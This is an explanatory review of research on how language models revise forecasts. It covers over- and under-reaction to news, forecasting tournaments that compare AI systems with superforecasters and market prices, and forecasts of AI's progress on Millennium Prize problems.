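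Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of 40 past values and asked for forecasts, then revealed the next value and asked again, for five rounds. They did this for 600 simulated series with ρ between 0 and 1, and estimated the value of ρ that each model's forecasts implied. One step ahead, the smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) forecast as if deviations last longer than they do, like the people in the original experiment. The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to correct one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead.

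The larger models began to overestimate persistence one step ahead too when the researchers told them what kind of equation produced the series. The same information had made no difference to people. So telling a model more about a process doesn't always improve its forecasts, though naming the disease data helped in the measles test.

These models are several generations old, but *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found a related bias in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. The paper measured whether the model changed its forecasts too much in response to each new value. When the model raised a forecast by 10, the outcome fell short of the new forecast on average by about 4.6 when ρ was 0 and about 2.6 when ρ was 1.

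The second figure is more revealing because, when ρ is 1, the series has no average to return to and the best forecast is the latest value, which is level persistence. The model apparently expected the latest move to continue, which is trend persistence. However, random variation in its forecasts could produce some of the same pattern, because a forecast that is too high by accident looks like an excessive revision.

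Gao and colleagues also gave the model the past 12 monthly returns of large American companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by about 3.9 points. In reality, high monthly returns tend to reverse slightly, and the model forecast this reversal after further training on real returns.

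This can count as level or trend persistence, depending on what the model is forecasting. A return is the rate at which a share price changes, so a model that expects last month's high return to persist is holding the level of returns too long and extending the trend in the price too far.

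## Do models revise enough when news arrives?

If models merely lack recent news, giving it to them should move their forecasts by the right amount. In Daily Oracle, news articles made some models more accurate, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether a model revised its forecast too little or too much. Among researchers who have measured how far forecasts move, some find that models barely respond to news, while others find that a few headlines push them much too far.

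The right amount depends on how much likelier the news is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't:

new odds = old odds × P(news if the event will happen) / P(news if it won't)

Statisticians call the last ratio the Bayes factor. Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of resigning this month, or odds of 1 to 9, and then cancels a foreign trip. If ministers about to resign cancel trips four times as often as other ministers, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. A forecaster who moves to 13% has under-reacted, and one who moves to 70% has over-reacted.

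Nobody knows the true Bayes factor of a real news story, so researchers compare models with human forecasters, market prices or eventual outcomes, and whether models seem to revise enough depends partly on which comparison they use.

### Small models and the Metaculus crowd

The main evidence for under-reaction comes from EvolveCast, a test that Yuan, Ding and Vlachos introduced in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each, and treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one closest to it in meaning, which gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model made one forecast as of the question's date, without news, and another as of the news item's date, with the headline in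 the prompt. The researchers compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the crowd's forecast.

They tested three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a non-reasoning counterpart of each. They conclude that models often revise in the right direction but by much too little.

Their figures only weakly support the first half of that conclusion. They classed each change as up, down or still, and the models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's class 22% to 35% of the time. Random guessing would match 33%. The models did better when asked only which way the news should move the forecast. The two larger reasoning models then matched the crowd 47% and 49% of the time, so they could interpret the headlines better than their probabilities suggested.

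The evidence on the size of revisions is also hard to interpret. The models' revisions typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points (the square root of a mean squared error of 0.023 to 0.027). But the error is the same whether a model moves 15 points too far or 15 points too little. The models also had to state probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't go from 60% to 65%, which is the researchers' own example of a good revision.

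The change in the crowd's forecast also reflected everything that had happened since the question's date, while the model usually read one headline. When Yuan and colleagues supplied all the updates, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd less often. They also more often expected a rise when the crowd's forecast had not changed, which is over-reaction in models that supposedly respond too little. Even adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt brought no measurable improvement, which suggests that these models were too weak to make good use of any evidence.

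Yuan and colleagues judge a model's revisions against the crowd's because judging a single revision by the outcome would penalize sensible uncertainty. That is true for one question, but over many questions outcomes are the better standard. If the crowd revises too slowly, a model that revises correctly will seem to over-react.

### Caution is not the same as expecting no change

Larger models showed a different kind of caution in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models in Prophet Arena on live questions from the betting site Kalshi. Every model received the same news and the current market prices. On questions that resolved Yes, most models had given lower probabilities than the market. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was furthest below the market, even when traders were nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes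 went slightly above it when it was between 50% and 60%.

Looking only at events that happened makes caution seem worse than it is. Suppose ten events each have a market probability of 80%, and eight happen. Among those eight, a forecaster who said 95% looks better than the market and one who said 70% looks worse, although 80% was exactly right. Over all the markets, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout did worse, at 0.219. But both models were better calibrated than the market, as were the three others that Yang and colleagues highlight.

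Avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 can also make a forecaster expect more change. A cautious forecaster pulls every probability towards 50%. If a president has a 3% chance of leaving office this year, this forecaster might say 15%, five times the true figure. A forecaster with status quo bias would put the chance too low, perhaps at 1%.

The two faults produce similar errors only when a change is likely. For example, if the president has already announced a resignation, a forecaster with either fault will give the departure too low a probability. Researchers can tell the faults apart by also looking at changes that were unlikely. Prophet Arena isn't well suited to this, because 76% of its events were about sport, and neither side's victory in a match is the status quo.

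Its results over time are better evidence that models are slow to revise. Several models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached, because traders took in late news faster. But the models may have been slow only because the news hadn't reached them. They depended on what a search tool built on GPT-4o had found, while traders in some sports markets can watch the score and trade during the match.

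### Models that follow a question over time

Newer tests let models search for news themselves and return to the same question. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several dates, using only articles available by each date. Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. With tools, scores averaged 0.670 over the first third of an event's life and 0.606 over the final third. Without tools, they barely changed. (Most events had more than two possible outcomes, and adding up the squared errors for all of them gives higher scores than yes-or-no questions do.)

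The forecasts improved most at the dates when models recorded more new evidence, as the missing-news view predicts. But the best model still did worse than the market, scoring 0.546 against the market's 0.498. On average, the models revised their forecasts in a useful direction, though these scores don't show whether they revised too little, revised too much or missed important articles.

Some models fail to revise because they never go back to the question. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 one day at a time and let models choose when to update their forecasts on 330 questions. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the date, so the researchers added prompts encouraging them to update. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates of the models tested and performed poorly.

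GPT-5.5 did best. It moved ahead of Polymarket on some questions, such as who would win the Super Bowl, and lagged behind on others, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. Goel and colleagues also found models treating conclusions in their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. This may help explain why carrying a notebook from one date to the next improved Brier scores for only six of the 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo*.

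More research doesn't always lead to better revisions. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), two models became more confident as they researched on all three sets of questions, but the more confident forecasts weren't always better. Some revisions had causes other than news. One model cut its probability to 45% after noticing that only events after the market's creation counted and checking a market price that favoured No.

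### Recent headlines and rumours

Models can also revise too much. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions, both without news and with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered No with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from April and May that described such a rise as likely, it switched to Yes with a confidence of 0.65. The correct answer was No, because the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline and they weren't.

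Their example of recency bias, in which the latest news outweighs longer experience, is less convincing. A model first answered that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6050 on 13 June. After reading about record highs, it changed its answer to Yes with a confidence of 0.54. The new answer was wrong, but 0.54 is only slightly above even odds.

The results for all 150 questions are more informative. These are the percentages of correct answers, with 25 questions in each category:

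| Category | Four-model average, no news | Four-model average, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

On average, news helped with finance and sports but hurt with technology and entertainment. The overall decline came from the three older models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 did at least as well with news in every category, but it got only five more answers right out of 150, which is weak evidence that news helped it.

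The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. At that accuracy, the score could be at most 0.34, even if the model were certain of every wrong answer and barely above 50% on every right one. Most likely, the model sometimes gave its confidence in its chosen answer, and the researchers scored that number as the probability of Yes.

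### When repeated coverage looks like confirmation

A forecaster can also overreact by counting the same news more than once. Suppose an event has a 15% chance, and a report triples the odds, which raises the chance to about 35%. If five newspapers carry the same report, the chance should still be about 35%. A forecaster who treats the five copies as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and arrive at 98%.

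In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a paper mainly about deception, Lu and Zhang (2026) found signs of this in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Five invented articles raised one model's estimate that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. But one of those articles reported a bankruptcy filing, and a person who believed it might have raised their estimate just as much.

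The runs with genuine news are better evidence. Of the 500 questions, 15% resolved Yes. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 33% without news and 49% with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored about 0.127. The news contained useful information, since the model became slightly better at ranking events that happened above those that didn't, but it pushed the probabilities much too high.

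Lu and Zhang report that the average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Some of that rise may be reasonable, because events that are about to happen attract more coverage. But two other results suggest that the number of articles itself affects forecasts. Adding five invented articles that gave equal weight to both sides still raised forecasts by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. When Qwen2.5-7B made a separate forecast from each real article and the researchers took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222.

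Lu and Zhang also tried instructing the model to weigh base rates heavily. They told it that most such questions resolve No, that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen, and that it should move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. The average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, and the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184.

The instruction may not explain all of the improvement, because this version of the system also used a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. The system still did worse than the same model with neither news nor the instruction. The instruction also gives the model part of the answer, since most of these questions resolved No, as most Metaculus questions do. In a period of upheaval, the same advice could make a model miss changes that the news had correctly reported.

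A model whose sources share a slant will go wrong even if it never counts a story twice. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* examined 111 prediction markets about Ukraine.

In this 2026 study, English-language news pushed forecasts about territory in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced the bias. The researchers blame the sources more than the models, because a model whose training data already included the outcomes had the same error rate. That result could also mean the model relied on the articles over what it had learned in training.

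### A war followed as it unfolded

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast the war between Iran, Israel and the United States that began at the end of February 2026. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the models received news from before that moment. They gave probabilities for 42 specific developments, such as Iranian retaliation. At every moment they also answered five broad questions, including how and when the conflict would end.

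Their expectations changed a lot that week. Before the first strikes, they all expected a fairly quick resolution. By 6 March, they generally expected a fragile pause after four to eight weeks and no durable settlement for months or years.

The previous war, in June 2025, had lasted 12 days, and Iran's response had been restrained. Several models also considered this precedent and rejected it, partly because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and might be less afraid of a wider war.

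Sometimes a model gave too much weight to dramatic news. Gemini 3.1 Flash put the chance of direct British involvement much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did, apparently because opposition politicians were calling for it. The other two gave more weight to the lack of British warships in the Gulf.

Li and colleagues scored the forecasts by subtracting the average gap between probability and outcome from 1, so that 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.50. The models averaged 0.79 on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production, and 0.67 on political signals. They scored lowest on the questions for 3 March, when they forecast that the war would likely draw in more countries. They averaged 0.55 on those questions, and Claude scored 0.35. The models probably forecast more escalation than had occurred by the time the researchers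 checked, about two weeks later.

This score rewards overstating one's confidence, so it can't fairly compare cautious and confident models. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.58 by forecasting 70% and 0.70 by forecasting 100%.

The case is also a limited test of revision. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model had no earlier forecast of its own to revise. The models may also have seen news from after the date assigned to a question. One answer that the researchers place at 28 February mentions Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March.

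### Too much movement for noise, too little for lasting change

The most direct measurement of revisions uses laboratory results instead of news. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in certain cancer cells. The researchers then showed the models up to 16 related results and compared the changes in their probabilities with whether the hypotheses turned out to be supported.

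A slope, β, summarises the comparison. If a model's revision multiplies the odds by 4, the evidence justifies multiplying them by about 4^β. A β of 1 means the revisions are the right size, and a β of 0.5 means the odds should only have doubled. Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a β below 1, so they all over-reacted. Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a β of 0.13.

Yet these models' probabilities were also too low overall. They averaged less than 50%, although the researchers had chosen the hypotheses so that half were supported. A model can therefore give probabilities that are too low and still revise them too far with each new result. This test used biological results rather than news, but Gao and colleagues also found over-reaction in number series, at all six levels of persistence they tested.

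In one experiment, older models revised their forecasts too much when conditions were stable and too little when they weren't. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had the models play managers who forecast demand for a product. In the stable version, demand varied randomly around a fixed level, so the best forecast didn't change after a surprise. In the unstable version, most surprises were lasting shifts in the level, and the best forecast moved 94% of the way to the latest figure. GPT-4 moved its forecast 16% of the way in the stable version and 33% in the unstable one.

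Suppose GPT-4 had forecast demand of 100, and actual demand was 150. It would raise its next forecast to about 108 when the right forecast was still 100, and to only about 117 when the right forecast was 147. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern. The original study predicted these errors in people, so the models may have been imitating human managers.

Whether a language model under-reacts therefore depends on the model, whether it looks for news, and what kind of news it finds. Small models often revise in the wrong direction, and they can revise much too far in response to speculative coverage. Newer models usually benefit from news but don't reliably revise by the right amount. This matters for structural breaks because, as the demand experiment suggests, a forecaster who makes a similar, modest revision after every surprise will revise too much when the surprise is noise and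 too little when the world has changed.

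## Do forecasting tournaments test for sudden change?

Entrants in a live forecasting tournament predict events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The best AI systems now do about as well in these tournaments as the best human forecasters. This is good evidence that a system with access to news can keep up with ordinary events. It is much weaker evidence that a system can anticipate structural breaks, because breaks probably decide few of the questions and underestimating their likelihood barely worsens a forecaster's score.

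### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. A computer program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from public data, such as whether an economic statistic will be higher on a given date. The market questions come from four forecasting sites (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, considers the market questions in some ways the better test of human-like judgement, because models have an advantage in looking up data and calculating base rates.

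The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions too.

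Systems that are "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still differ from them in accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a real difference could also produce such p-values if the test had too few questions.

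### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cups

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus chooses ten professional forecasters, or Pros, for their records on the site. The opposing team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. The bot team's score on each question is

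100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. (For numerical questions, b and p are the probability densities at the actual value.) A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. We can convert the average score into the typical percentage by which the bots' probability for the actual outcome fell short of the Pros':

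| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Luck can't plausibly explain the gap in the second quarter of 2025, for which Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The small improvement from spring to summer could also easily be luck.

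These results apply only to the best systems. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and the top four individual forecasters were all Pros. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

The Metaculus Cups are less controlled, and anyone can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and that a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup's interim standings on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls the Cups "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".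 The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### What the results refute

The tournaments show that some AI systems can follow a changing world when they can search. FutureEval's spring questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. If the best systems had ignored everything after their training cutoffs, they would probably have done much worse than professionals who were reading the news.

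Some systems find information that few human forecasters would look for. De Neufville reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

It is less clear how much of this success depends on recent news. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The bot that used a news service called AskNews did better than the one with no search, but their confidence intervals overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 is an older model and may have used the articles poorly. Base rates and the background supplied with each question may also have been enough to answer many of them.

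### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute also acknowledges the main problem. It warns that its ForecastBench comparison relies on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

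The extrapolation is necessary because the people and the AI systems answered different questions. For market questions, the Institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated these figures in August 2026. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference, on the questions it answered, was −0.0220.

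The gap between those two differences is only 0.0047, and the confidence interval for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The comparison also assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. It makes the AI systems look worse than they are if traders have become more accurate since 2024, and better than they are if traders have become less accurate.

ForecastBench's published index can also mislead anyone who compares figures from different months. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index is

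(1 − √(d + C)) × 100

where d is the forecaster's average difference from the market and C is the market's average Brier score on all resolved questions. Between April and August, C rose by about 37% because the market found the newer questions harder. The superforecasters' d stayed at −0.0173, but their index still fell. The same formula applies to the AI systems, so comparing indices from the same day is safe.

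FutureEval avoids an old baseline because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots and can read each other's forecasts and comments. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin" in Metaculus's competitions as evidence that people were still ahead. The spring and summer results, published later, showed that this lead had almost disappeared.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 American races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, with one race still undecided. But the races weren't independent. The largest differences were in races where the superforecasters gave Democrats better chances than Polymarket did and the Democrats won, so a single national swing could explain much of the gap. The comparison didn't include an AI system.

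The Institute promised new superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any by early December. Those forecasts would update the comparison between superforecasters and models, but wouldn't necessarily show how either handles structural breaks.

### How many breaks could a tournament contain?

FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench has some questions with longer horizons, but a system can appear on its main leaderboard 50 days after submitting forecasts. It can appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days.

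Few structural breaks will happen in such short periods. If each question concerns something with a 10% chance per year of a structural break, the chance over 50 days is 1 − 0.9^(50/365), or 1.4%. Over four months it is 3.5%, so 99 questions that all stayed open that long would contain about three breaks.

A tournament with so few breaks can easily miss a serious status quo bias. Suppose three of the 99 questions have a break. The Pros give each possible break a 3% chance, which is about right, and the bots give each one half that, 1.5%. On the three questions with a break, the bots score 100 × ln(1.5/3), or −69. On the other 96 they score 100 × ln(98.5/97), or +1.5, because they were more confident that nothing would happen. Their average over all 99 questions is −0.6.

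FutureEval's spring margin of error was 3.6 points either way, six times as large as that effect. If scores varied as much from question to question as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 3,500 shared questions to reduce the margin to 0.6 points. So the bots could have halved the probability they gave to every break and still have appeared to tie with the Pros.

The spring results hint that the bots weren't biased in this way. The Pros outscored them on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern would appear if the bots were less confident than the Pros. If the Pros give the expected outcome 97% and the bots give it 93%, the bots score 4 points lower than the Pros when it happens and 85 points higher when it doesn't. The bots may therefore have given surprising outcomes more probability than the Pros did. But the bots averaged +3.47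 on numerical questions and −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, so their large wins may instead have come from forecasting quantities well.

Many ForecastBench questions are also unlikely to have surprising outcomes. Good Judgment says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters worried the test's design would favour AI. Even questions about sudden change may not test for it well if no sudden change happens. For example, none of the tenfold conflict spikes in Murphy's count occurred.

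### Forecasts of quantities

ForecastBench has only had yes-or-no questions so far. As the simulated epidemics and strategy games showed, scores on such questions can fail to reveal forecasts that are thousands or millions of times too high. The Institute also promised questions for autumn 2026 that would ask for quantiles, such as a 90th percentile. Like the new superforecaster forecasts, these don't seem to have appeared by early December.

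FutureEval is also poorly suited to detecting absurdly high forecasts, even though numerical questions already make up 31% of it. Its numerical questions have lower and upper bounds, and Metaculus's software rejects any forecast that puts little or no probability between them. Metaculus acknowledges that bots therefore aren't penalized for their very worst numerical forecasts. It reports that its own bots, especially those with weaker models, occasionally tried to submit such forecasts.

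The logarithmic score also does not depend on how far the rest of a forecast's probability lies from the outcome. Two forecasters who give the same probability to values near the outcome get the same score, even if one puts the rest just above those values and the other puts it at the upper bound.

### Forecasting with the market price in view

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question. Traders usually move the price when something important happens, so a system can respond to events by following the price, without working out what the events mean.

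Dominus compared the scores of ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that other entrants can use, with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' changes to it made the forecast worse.

Some more elaborate systems also stay close to the market. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard were within half a percentage point of a market price. Sensible forecasters will tend to agree on the many market questions that were nearly settled, so this doesn't prove copying. The evidence of copying is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, according to earlier work by the Institute, cited by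 Good Judgment.

Dominus also tested whether any forecaster could reliably beat the market, repeatedly resampling the questions to see whether luck could explain the difference between each of 527 entries and the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

This comparison used the market price from the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as using the price that forecasters were given, which was ten days older. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entrant who copied the older price would seem to lose to the market by 0.0076 on average. About a quarter of the entries on the published leaderboard did better than that entrant would have, though Dominus didn't test how many did so by luck.

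The fresher price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can look it up, which is the reason the Institute gave Dominus for using it. But the test supports only the claim that no entrant reliably beat the price available on the day, not that none reliably beat the price it was given.

Even that claim partly reflects how strict the test was. With 527 tests, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001. Cassi's system had 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, whom the Institute had used as its benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Institute had singled out because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

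A system that forecasts as well as the market may not independently assess when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on past US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system performed as well as the market. According to its explanation for one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Following the market can also mean copying its mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply, implying that the Federal Reserve had become more likely to stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company chose this example itself, and the superforecasters would have been wrong if the collapse had changed the Federal Reserve's policy. But the example does show that a large price movement doesn't prove there has been a structural break.

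Crowd forecasts may be least reliable on some of the subjects where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts that found the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

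Many questions people ask a chatbot have no market. A hospital manager who wants to know whether a supplier will fail can't give the model a market price that already reflects the latest news. A system's ForecastBench score on market questions may therefore overstate how well it would notice and interpret a change for that manager.

### Results on surprising outcomes

None of the tournament analyses cited here reports separate scores for surprising and unsurprising outcomes. Metaculus separates its spring results by question type. One numerical question was about the average American petrol price in April 2026, about a month after the war with Iran began. The published averages don't show whether bots did worse than Pros on questions that the war affected.

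Dominus comes closest to such a comparison by grouping ForecastBench questions by how far the market price was from 50%. Forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The gap in average Brier score between the groups nearest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035, but among the 90 strongest entries the gap was only 0.013.

This comparison doesn't separate surprising outcomes from expected ones. Traders won't be surprised by either outcome of an event priced at 50%. They will be surprised when a merger they gave a 3% chance happens, but Dominus's groups combine such questions with the far more numerous ones where the merger didn't happen.

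Tournaments also rarely use conditional questions, such as how much petrol will cost if a war closes a shipping route. Someone preparing for a structural break needs answers to these questions, but a tournament can score an answer only if the condition comes true.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. The Institute is working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

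## Forecasts of AI progress as a test case

Tournaments contain few sudden changes, but AI has changed quickly, and people have recorded many forecasts about it. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. His example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a million-dollar prize for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had a recognised solution at the time.

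On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

### What counts as solving a problem

Alexander doesn't name the forecasters who gave 5% or quote the question they answered. That makes the forecast hard to judge, because the right answer depends heavily on the question's wording.

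The best-documented version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median for 2030 was about 20% in both groups. The median expert gave 60% for 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

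One of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On his reading, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so Mayland put the probability of meeting that deadline at 2%. He put it at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

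Under this rule, the Navier–Stokes proof can't count before September 2028. Mayland's 2% forecast will almost certainly look accurate when the question resolves, although AI did the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off". It was a poor estimate of what AI could do, but if he was answering the LEAP question, as the date suggests, 7% was slightly too high.

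How to judge the 5% forecast also depends on the question's resolution criteria. If an announced proof was enough, the unlikely event happened. If the question required the Clay Institute's recognition, no proof from 2026 could have counted, and the forecasters should have said 0%.

Another version, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. People could argue over whether OpenAI's system operated independently. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that several mathematicians coordinated them without contributing as subject experts.

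### The record of human forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

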